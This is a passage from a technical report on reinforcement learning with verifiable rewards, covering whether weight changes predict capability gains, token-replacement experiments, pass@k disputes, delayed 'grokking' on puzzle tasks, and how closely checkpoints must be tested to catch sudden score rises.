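$$\|\Delta R\| \approx \eta\, r\sqrt{u},$$

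where $R$ is the remixing matrix and $r$ is the number of directions kept. With one parameter instead of 100, a learning rate ten times as high moves the model's weights just as far. The reimplementation sets its learning rates in this way, so that adapters of different sizes move at the same speed.

### Weight distance as an alarm

A developer could compare a model's weights before and after training much more cheaply than running a set of capability tests. The comparison would be a useful alarm only if a small change in the weights meant a small change in ability. There is a mathematical reason not to expect this. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, the change in the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, is approximately

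$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta,$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction. Zhu and colleagues use this relation to show that a small change in output implies a small change in the weights, provided that the output has some minimum sensitivity to them. The reverse does not follow. If the output is 10,000 times as sensitive in one direction as in another, a change a hundredth as long has the same effect. And even a small change in the output can raise a benchmark score sharply if it makes the model finish its answers or choose a better method.

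In Zhu and colleagues' table, the supervised and reinforcement-learning versions of Qwen3-14B-Base had similar mathematics scores, although supervised training changed 81.2% of the weights and reinforcement learning changed 31.7%. Switching from AdamW to SGD reduced the number of changed weights more than a hundredfold without a clear change in scores. An alarm based on the share of changed weights would respond mainly to the training method, learning rate and number format.

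Tracking the changes from one update to the next does not solve the problem. When Miahi and Belilovsky trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, its accuracy on validation problems rose steadily while more than 99.4% of its weights stayed the same at each update. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) examines a PPO run in which accuracy rose and fell between checkpoints.

Large changes to the weights can also have little effect on performance. Storing weights in 32 bits makes nearly all of them change without improving the model. When Mao and colleagues trained on random tokens alone, the adapter weights changed but arithmetic scores stayed almost the same.

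Comparing weights can show that two checkpoints are identical, so only one needs testing. It might also help detect an unusual update within a run whose settings stay fixed, though none of these studies tested it for that purpose. Their evidence on scores comes mostly from mathematics and from models with up to 14 billion weights, but it shows that a small weight change can accompany a large gain. A developer who finds that a checkpoint's weights have barely changed therefore still has to test what the model can do.

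## How much of the gain comes from a few tokens

RLVR can raise scores while changing the model's preferred next token at very few points. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the gain comes from those points by changing individual tokens as Qwen3-4B-Base generated its answers, leaving its weights unchanged. They used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, where the base model scored 10.00% and their GRPO-trained version scored 19.32%.

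### Replacing tokens as the model writes

Zhang and colleagues ran the two models side by side and built each response as follows:

1. Both models read the problem and everything written so far, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. The program compares the two models' first choices, the tokens they consider most probable.
3. If the first choices differ, the program writes the trained model's. If they agree, the base model draws a token at random from its own probabilities, at temperature 0.6.
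4. Both models then read the extended text, and the process repeats until the response ends or reaches 8,192 tokens.

The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and pass@1 rose to 18.44%. The share of the gain recovered is

$$R = \frac{\text{pass@1(mixed)} - \text{pass@1(base)}}{\text{pass@1(trained)} - \text{pass@1(base)}},$$

which comes to 90.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 77.0% to 108.6%. On MATH-500, the method recovered 106.6% of the gain for this pair of models, 88.6% for Qwen3-8B and 86.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

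High recovery is partly built into the method. The output uses the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differ, and elsewhere the base model usually writes the token that both prefer. If both models always wrote their first choice, the combined output would be identical to the trained model's. The more informative result is therefore that their first choices differed at only about 4% of positions after 460 steps of training.

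### Why 4% is a large intervention

A mixed response contains about 250 replacements, and each one alters what the base model writes next. Average response length rose from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504.

One AIME 2025 problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The base model failed all 16 attempts. It could split the equation into two families of solutions, but it never checked whether they overlap. In one mixed response, the trained model chose 84 of the 2,085 tokens and the base model chose the rest. The response counted 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, for a total of 118. The base model's first choice for the next token would have started a new section, but the trained model's was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the remaining text, checking for overlap, finding that (0, 0) belongs to both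 families, and giving the correct answer, 117.

Even if each replacement is plausible under the base model, the model may be very unlikely to make all of them. If it gives the trained model's token a probability of 0.3 at each of 250 positions, the chance of choosing that token every time is $0.3^{250}$, or about $10^{-131}$. The base model would not have to match every replacement, since many only change the wording, but a small share of tokens can still give it a lot of guidance.

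### The opening word

All 1,920 mixed responses began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. To measure the effect of that word alone, Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with it and write the rest unaided.

| Who chooses the tokens | pass@1 | Share of the gain | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 0% | 30.00 |
| Base model after a forced "Alright" | 13.23 | 35% | 35.00 |
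| The same, with the base model's first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.74 | 51% | 36.67 |
| Base model, with the trained model's first choice wherever they disagree | 18.44 | 90.5% | 43.33 |
| Trained model | 19.32 | 100% | 40.00 |

The 35% figure is rough, because the base model's pass@1 varied from about 8.2% to 10.26% between runs. Part of the effect may come from correcting a mismatch between the prompt and the model. In 42.8% of the mixed responses, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the chat template instead of starting a solution.

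A forced opening can do much more on other models. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) searched for effective two-token openings without using an answer key. They listed openings the base model was already likely to write and picked the one after which its sampled answers agreed with one another most. For OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights, this was a full stop with a blank line, followed by "Okay". It raised MATH-500 accuracy from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. On Qwen3-14B, "Alright" followed by a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of the trained version.

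Longer responses alone do not explain this, because some other openings made OLMo 3 write about twice as much as "Okay" did but gave lower scores than no forced opening. The effect seems to come from the training data, where "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in OLMo 3's mid-training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that data and repeated the mid-training. Opening with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% after mid-training on the unedited sample.

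It is unclear why the opening recovers so much more of the gain here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Harder problems can't fully explain it, because the two-token openings also brought both models close to their trained versions on AIME 2024. The experiments also used different models, and Wang, Dravid and colleagues allowed responses of up to 31,744 tokens, so these differences may contribute. In their own training runs, forcing the opening on the untrained model had the same effect as about 100 steps of GRPO on OLMo 3 and 50 on Qwen3-14B.

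### The later choices

After the same opening, the trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points to pass@1 (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6), or 56% of the gain. Some of this could come from not drawing tokens at random where the models disagree. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's top choice at those positions, pass@1 rose by only 1.5 points. The other 3.7 points depend on using the trained model's token.

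Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct mixed responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About 75% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and 2.6% were opening or pause words such as "Wait" or the prefix "Re" (as in "Re-examining"). Still, the trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, so the team tested whether inserting such words by rule would help.

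Forcing the base model to produce the tokens "Wait" or "Re" made it less accurate. A rule that forced "Wait" when the model began a new section right after a formula lowered pass@1 to 4.48%. A similar rule for "Re" gave 4.32%, and both rules together gave 2.29%. Another rule forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens. Pass@1 under that rule was 6.25%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. A pause is useful when there is something to check, but these rules also interrupted sound reasoning. They were crude, and a learned rule might do better.

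### Other replacement experiments

Several earlier studies from 2026 also found that much of the gain comes from a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, inserted the trained model's tokens into the base model's responses where the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. The team also did the reverse, and replacing about 5% of the tokens in a trained Qwen2.5-32B's responses lowered its AIME 2024 accuracy from 25.5% to about the base model's 8.2%. In both directions, accuracy changed gradually as the team replaced more tokens, so the gain does not depend on a single token.

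In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, to guide Qwen3-0.6B-Base. They report that replacing 4% of tokens closes 91% of the gap between the small base model and its own reasoning version on pass@8, and about 53% on single-attempt accuracy. Because the guide is a larger model, the result does not show what training changed in the small one.

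| Study | Base model | Tokens replaced | Test | Base | Mixed | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 4% | AIME 2022–2025 | 10.0 | 18.4 | 19.3 |
| *Sparse but Critical*, GRPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 3.9% | AIME 2024 | 8.2 | over 25 | 25.5 |
| *Sparse but Critical*, DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 7.8% | AIME 2024 | 8.2 | over 44 | 44.8 |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 4% | Six mathematics tests | 13.0 | 29.1 | 43.4 |

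The gain depends heavily on which tokens are replaced. Shen and colleagues reached only 26.4% when they replaced 25% of tokens at random positions. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), also from the Qwen Pilot Team, matched trained models by replacing about 10% of tokens, choosing those that training had made much less likely. Random replacement improved scores far more slowly.

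*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of base and trained models and found that their top-ranked tokens differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. The trained model's top token was nearly always among the base model's top five. The paper reports that replacing the base model's tokens with the trained model's at these positions recovers the trained model's accuracy exactly, but this is almost guaranteed because both models always output their top-ranked token. A more informative control inserted a random token from the base model's top 20 at the same positions, and this did no better than leaving the base model's output unchanged.

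### More problems solved in many attempts

Token replacement also preserves more of the base model's variety than training does. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.64% of Zhang and colleagues' AIME problems, the trained model 61.40% and token replacement 67.50%. The lead over the trained model is 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). The lead over the base model is similar, but its interval just includes zero. Alternating between the models, with the trained model writing 92% of the responses and the base model the rest, solved only 61.45%.

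The comparison gives each method the same number of attempts, but the mixed method runs two models for every token. The results also don't show whether training adds new abilities, because the extra solutions come from a combination of models.

### Looking for the tokens without the trained model

The method uses the trained model at every position, so it shows which positions account for the gain but not whether the base model could achieve it alone. The positions are fairly easy to find, though choosing the right token at each one is harder. A small classifier using only the base model's probabilities and each token's place in the response could rank a position where training had greatly changed the predictions above another position about 97% of the time.

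Power sampling favours whole responses to which the base model assigns high probability. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed drawing each response $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p$ is the base model's probability and $\alpha = 4$. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to two solutions with probability 0.3 each. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 gives more weight to the first opening, because $0.4^4 = 0.0256$ is more than $2 \times 0.3^4 = 0.0162$. A temperature of 1/4 gives more weight to the second, because it applies the exponent to each opening's total probability, and $0.6^4$ is more than $0.4^4$.

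Calculating these probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible response. Karan and Du instead generate a response in blocks, repeatedly regenerate it from a random position onward, and accept or reject each new version according to its probability. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised MATH-500 accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% they got with GRPO. But low temperature alone raised it to 69.0%, a gain about three quarters as large.

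Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6, which left power sampling less to gain.

| Base model and test | Always first choice | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.80 | 71.10 | 73.45 | 84.37 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.67 | 10.00 | 9.58 | 23.13 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.33 | 9.58 | 13.75 | 22.92 |
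| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 26.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.33 | 20.83 | 20.42 | 26.25 |

Power sampling helped a little on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. It also raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% and nearly doubled the share that ended in repetition.

The sampler may be partly responsible. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, observe that rewriting from random positions tends to change details but not the main decisions, so they rewrite from points where the model is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tried a related restriction, which scored 9.84% on AIME.

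But better sampling might not be enough. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) show that existing samplers do not reach the intended distribution with realistic amounts of compute. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to match that distribution more closely, the model collapsed into giving very short answers, which have high probability because they contain few tokens.

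Knowing the correct answers makes it easier to find the right tokens. Akgül and colleagues had base models write 20 responses to each of 50 problems and marked them right or wrong. They then trained a small adapter to favour the choices in correct responses, only at points where the base model was uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B's average over six benchmarks rose from 35.1% to 47.2%, compared with 41.0% and 48.5% for two published reinforcement-learning versions. The method doesn't use a model already trained with reinforcement learning, but like RLVR it requires a way to check which answers are correct.

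## Skills that a short run does not produce

Most of the fast gains described so far are consistent with training eliciting abilities that the base model already had. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can also build abilities that a model lacks. If it can, those gains should come later, because GRPO gets no training signal from a problem while every rollout fails.

### The pass@k dispute

If RLVR adds no new abilities, a base model with enough attempts should solve everything its trained version can. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model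 led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one of the team's own training runs, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt (pass@1) but fell with 256 attempts (pass@256). Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model's abilities set the limit.

The test shows that a base model can reach many of these answers, but not that it can do so often enough to be useful. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 64% chance of counting as solved at $k = 1{,}024$. Training that raised the success rate on such problems to 90% would make the model far more useful but add little to pass@1,024. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as $k$ grows, the measure approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving.

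Some of the base model's successes may also be lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a correct answer only if another model judges its reasoning sound, and finds that Qwen2.5-32B often reaches correct answers through flawed reasoning. But guessing cannot explain all of these successes. Yue and colleagues read the responses to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. In their tests, the base model also overtook the trained one on programming tasks, where a guess almost never passes every test.

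Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asked whether the crossings are statistically real. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, only one narrowly showed both a lead at small k and a deficit at large k, and that result did not survive correction for multiple testing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) cites a drop in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 on Qwen3-14B as evidence that reinforcement learning does not expand a model's abilities, but on a 30-problem exam that drop would amount to one problem.

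Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems, allowing about 32,000 tokens per response. None of the problems appeared in DeepScaleR-1.5B's training data.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Where it first falls behind its base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | between $k = 11$ and $k = 61$ |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | between $k = 12$ and $k = 63$ |
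| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no supported deficit |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no supported deficit |

The token limit matters because base models produce long, rambling responses. On an earlier set of 1,000 problems, an 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's responses and 12.2% of DeepScaleR's. The crossing disappeared under that limit.

Where the crossing is real, Yang traces it to a small minority of problems. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Training helped with hard problems on average, but on 2 to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer.

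Coverage can also grow. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics for 200 steps. Its pass@1,024 fell on most mathematics benchmarks, but on BoxNet, a task it rarely solved before, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that during ordinary training some unsolvable problems become solvable while some solvable ones become unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems can fall even when the model has learned to solve new ones.

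Even a rise in pass@1,024 does not prove that the model learned a new method. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that making rare strategies more common is enough to raise the score. They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach missing from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. These approaches were not necessarily new, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 responses 44% of the time.

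### Thousands of steps

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) write in *RL Grokking Recipe* that ProRL's evidence of expanded abilities comes from letter puzzles on which the base model did poorly. This evidence is compatible with Yang's table, which covers only competition mathematics.

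Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe how such a run proceeds in *Scaling Up RL*, a related NVIDIA report. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 136,000 problems in five domains. When they extended the first stage, the model's score on programming contests fell sharply. They recovered by resetting the optimizer and the reference model used for the KL penalty, and repeated such resets over eight stages. Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

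Part of the improvement on puzzles came from learning the answer format. The starting model put its answers in LaTeX boxes when the puzzles asked for a different marker, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. On several harder puzzle categories, the model often made no meaningful progress even after long training. The team attributes this to missing skills or background knowledge.

Longer training also eventually brings little improvement. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a checkpoint that had already had 3,000 steps. Another 535 steps with 16 rollouts per problem raised its mathematics score only from 61.69 to 62.02. With 512 rollouts per problem and a similar total number of samples, the score reached 62.62, and later 63.03. The share of samples that training could use rose from 41% to 62%, because a larger group of answers is less likely to be all correct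 or all incorrect. The gains are small, but they suggest that part of the plateau came from sampling too few answers per problem.

### The arithmetic of a plateau

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance that a group of $n$ rollouts contains any success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.0001$ and $n = 8$, this is $1 - 0.9999^8 \approx 0.0008$, or one group in 1,250.

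| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.80% | 1.59% | 40.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.080% | 0.16% | 5.0% |

In the run that trained only on the wind problem, about 52 of the 128 groups in the first step should have contained the rewarded answer. At a success rate of 0.01%, a group with a success would turn up about once in ten steps. Larger groups solve this only with much more sampling. A group of 512 is about 62 times as likely to contain a success as a group of eight, but it requires 64 times as many samples.

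The same arithmetic can make the eventual rise look sudden. Suppose one number, the log-odds of success, controls $p$. The average push on that number from an accurate reward is proportional to $p(1-p)$, and $p$ responds to it at a rate of $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Starting from $p = 0.0001$, the first doubling takes about 5,000 units of time, while going from 10% to 90% takes about 27. GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds up the early part by a constant factor (about three for groups of eight), but the early speed still depends just as strongly on $p$. This is only a sketch, because real models share weights between many skills. It shows that one steady process can produce a long flat stretch and then an abrupt rise, without a sudden discovery.

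When the starting probability of success is effectively zero, training for longer may not help. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that learns from outcome rewards may need exponentially many rewards to improve significantly on the base model.

### From no successes to nearly all

Sun and colleagues built a test on which the base model starts with no measurable success. DELTA, their collection of programming tasks, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. In the HAS family of puzzles, a program must accept only tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

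Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test tasks in 128 attempts each, though 12,800 failures still allow an average success rate of up to about 0.02%. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed helped for about 100 steps, but progress then levelled off, with almost no program passing every test.

When training switched back to the pass-or-fail reward from that point, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. With 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, those 450 steps used about 346,000 rollouts. Sun and colleagues call the rise grokking, although performance on the training tasks had also been flat, unlike in classic grokking.

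The rise depended on what the model had practised beforehand.

| Preparation before pass-or-fail training on HAS | Result |
|---|---|
| None | No progress |
| Partial credit for test cases passed | About 450 flat steps, then nearly 100% |
| Basic puzzles, then puzzles about matching patterns | Nearly complete mastery |
| Basic puzzles, then puzzles about comparing numbers | Scores stay low |

The pattern-matching and number-comparison puzzles were about equally hard, so the outcome apparently depended on how closely the practice resembled the target. This fits the summary in *Where RL Breaks* (2026) that longer or staged training can go beyond sharpening but builds new strategies only from skills the base model already has. Replaying earlier successful solutions made the rise happen sooner. Showing the model its failed test cases made it happen sooner still, but made training less stable.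 On a harder family called PREPEND, partial credit rose a little, but no program passed every test.

A plateau can also appear when the model has some initial success. The same team trained the model on 6,000 basic tasks that involved writing simulations of bouncing balls. The model could already solve a few of them, but its score stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to around 70%. After training, it solved 60 to 70% of tasks that combined skills it had practised separately, such as simulating a moving box with gravity. It still almost never solved tasks that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a perfectly periodic path.

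DELTA is the best evidence here that RLVR can take a model from no observed successes to reliable ones. That evidence comes mainly from a 4-billion-parameter model on artificial tasks with automatic partial credit, which many real skills lack. Still, the results differ clearly from the Qwen2.5-Math experiments, where models improved within 50 steps even with faulty rewards because the useful behaviour was already common. On HAS, a correct reward produced no visible improvement for hundreds of steps.

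### Predicting the final level from part of a run

Other researchers have measured much smoother progress. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to relate computing, $C$, to the pass rate $R_C$ on held-out problems from the training dataset. They fitted

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the level at which the curve flattens, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. With $B = 2$, close to their fitted value for their best recipe, a run has 10% of its total gain at a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

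For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. For Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, the first 16,000 GPU-hours were enough to predict the results up to 45,000. Three repeated runs put the error in the final level, $A$, at about 0.02. Early scores alone would have been misleading, because some methods that scored higher with little compute had a lower final level.

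These curves are weak evidence about the start of training. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fits because including them made the fits less stable, and they measured the pass rate only every 100 steps. A jump within the first 50 steps, like those on Qwen2.5-Math, would fall between two measurements and outside the fit. The pass rate is also an average over 1,000 problems, so a sudden gain on a few of them would barely change the curve. Nor does the pass rate always track scores on separate benchmarks, which stopped improving in runs with small batches while the held-out pass rate kept rising.

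Cheng and colleagues tested predictions outside the training domain. They fitted a curve that levels off and a line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 steps of two Qwen3-14B runs. They then extended the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while the run that also included programming levelled off. Predictions held up well for mathematics and less well for programming and planning.

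All of these forecasts require data from a part of the run where the score is already changing. During the 450 flat steps on HAS, $R_C$ stayed close to $R_0$, so curves with midpoints anywhere beyond the data would have fitted about equally well, and so would a curve that never rose.

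## How closely checkpoints must be spaced

Fitting a curve to the flat part of a run cannot predict when the score will rise, so developers who want to notice a rise have to keep testing. How often they must test depends on how fast the score can change and how small a change the test can detect. The single-problem run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B provides figures for both.

### One run, interval by interval

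Wang and colleagues give MATH-500 scores at six stages of their run on the wind problem. These scores give the average gain per step in each interval and the number of steps needed to gain 6 points at that rate.

| Steps | MATH-500 at start and end | Points gained per step | Steps needed to gain 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 36.0 to 53.8 | 0.89 | 7 |
| 20 to 60 | 53.8 to 69.8 | 0.40 | 15 |
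| 60 to 500 | 69.8 to 70.4 | 0.0014 | 4,400 |
| 500 to 1,300 | 70.4 to 72.2 | 0.0023 | 2,700 |
| 1,300 to 1,860 | 72.2 to 74.0 | 0.0032 | 1,900 |

The first 60 steps, 3% of the run, produce 89% of the gain. The score rises about 650 times as fast in the first 20 steps as between steps 60 and 500.

A developer who tested only at steps 0 and 500 would have seen scores of 36.0% and 70.4%. A straight line between them gives 40.1% at step 60, almost 30 points below the model's actual score. The same two scores would also fit a steady climb or a jump at step 490.

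### What a test of 500 problems can detect

The 6 points in the last column come from measurement error. If two checkpoints have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and each answers its own random sample of $n$ problems, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

With 500 problems, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies is 3.2 points when both are near 50% and 2.9 points when both are near 70%. Two scores must therefore differ by about 6 points to be more than two standard errors apart. To keep neighbouring checkpoints within 6 points of each other, the developer would have to test about every 7 steps up to step 20 and every 15 steps from there to step 60. The score rises only 4.2 points over the remaining 1,800 steps, so by this criterion one more test at the end is enough.

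The figure of 7 steps assumes that the score rose steadily within the first interval. Wang and colleagues saved checkpoints only every 20 steps, so nobody knows whether it did. If all 17.8 points had arrived within 5 steps, the tests would have to be less than 2 steps apart. Scores rose faster in some of their other runs. Training on the problem ranked eleventh raised the model's score from 36.0% to that run's best of 64.0% by step 20, an average of about 6 points every 4 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 6.2 points in 4 steps from the entropy term alone.

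The choice of grader also affects how closely checkpoints must be spaced. At step 20, the model scored 53.8% with the grading program and 57.2% with QwQ-32B, which looked for a correct answer anywhere in the response. With QwQ-32B as the grader, the score rose 6 points about every 6 steps at first and about every 18 steps after that.

Testing at this spacing would still miss some changes if the developer compared each checkpoint only with the one before it. When the true change is exactly 6 points, the measured change exceeds 6 points only about half the time. A model that gained 3 points between each pair of tests could improve by 30 points over ten intervals without any pair looking unusual. It is safer to compare each checkpoint with the last one that went through a full evaluation. In the single-problem run, the score had risen by about 12 points after 14 steps, which a comparison with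 the untrained model would almost certainly have detected.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Even if the model does not change, two independent scores differ by more than two standard errors about 4.6% of the time. Testing every 7 steps over 2,000 steps gives 286 comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints, about 13 of which would look like real changes. A sensible response to an alarm is to repeat the test on new problems before doing anything expensive.

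### Comparing answers problem by problem

In practice both checkpoints answer the same 500 problems, and a developer can use this to detect smaller changes. Suppose that $b$ problems go from wrong to right between two checkpoints and $c$ go from right to wrong. The change in score is $(b-c)/n$. If there was no real change, its standard error is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n},$$

which depends only on the problems where the two checkpoints differ. This is the idea behind McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results.

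| Problems on which the checkpoints differ | Standard error of the change | Change needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 500 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 of 500 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 100 of 500 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 210 of 500 | 2.9 | 5.8 |

The last row corresponds to two models that each solve 70% of the problems independently of each other, and it matches the earlier figure of about 6 points. Neighbouring checkpoints usually agree on many more problems than that. If they differ on only 50 problems, a change of 2.8 points is detectable, and the model gains that much in about 3 steps at the initial rate.

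A test this sensitive can also detect score changes that training didn't cause. The untrained 1.5-billion-weight model scored 3.6 points higher on MATH-500 after the training software saved it at a higher numerical precision. A paired comparison could easily class that as an improvement, although the model had learned nothing. The same change in precision changed the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 1.0 point and that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 0.2. The starting model should therefore go through the same software as every later checkpoint. In the single-problem run, using a starting score of 39.6% instead of 36.0% lowers the early rate of improvement to 0.71 points per step and lengthens the first spacing from 7 steps to 8.

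How large a change a developer can safely miss depends on the ability being tested, and better statistics cannot determine it. A 6-point rise on a test of school mathematics is harmless, but the same rise on a test of breaking into real computer systems might not be. The developer should first choose the largest tolerable change, then make the test large enough to detect it. Halving the detectable change requires four times as many problems.

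### Schedules that start dense

Testing every 7 steps throughout the run would take 286 tests after the first, nearly all of them during the slow part. Testing often at the start and then widening the gaps would take fewer tests, but doubling the step number each time (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) is too coarse for this run. If the score rises steadily within each interval, it gains 8 points between steps 16 and 32 and another 11 between steps 32 and 64.

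Increasing the step number by a smaller multiple between tests works better. If the first test after the start is at step 7 and each later test is at a step number 30% higher than the last, neighbouring scores stay within about 6 points of each other throughout the run. Including the tests at the start and end, this takes 24 tests over 2,000 steps.

Frequent testing on a benchmark like MATH-500 adds little to the sampling that training already requires. Each test takes 500 responses, and 7 training steps take 7,168, so testing every 7 steps adds about 7%. Testing on all six of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, with the repeated runs on AMC and AIME, takes 2,247 responses and would add about 31%. Tests of dangerous abilities can take far more time and money, particularly if they involve human experts or trials with volunteers. Nobody can repeat such a trial every few steps, so the results of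 a quick automatic test have to determine when to run one.

Another option is to save checkpoints often but test those between two distant ones only when the two scores differ. After finding 36.0% at step 0 and 70.4% at step 500, a developer could test step 250, then step 125, and keep halving any interval across which the score changes by more than about 6 points. About ten extra tests would trace the whole early rise, if the checkpoints were saved. This shows when an ability appeared, but too late to stop the run, and it misses a score that rises and falls back between two tests. The score rose and fell in one of Mao and colleagues' random-reward runs, reaching 86.0% at step 300 and finishing at 22.5%.

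Any schedule with growing gaps relies on the fast changes coming early. In Sun and colleagues' experiment on the HAS puzzles, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. By then the 30% schedule has gaps of more than 100 steps, with tests at about steps 466 and 606. A rise that began just after step 466 could finish long before the next test.

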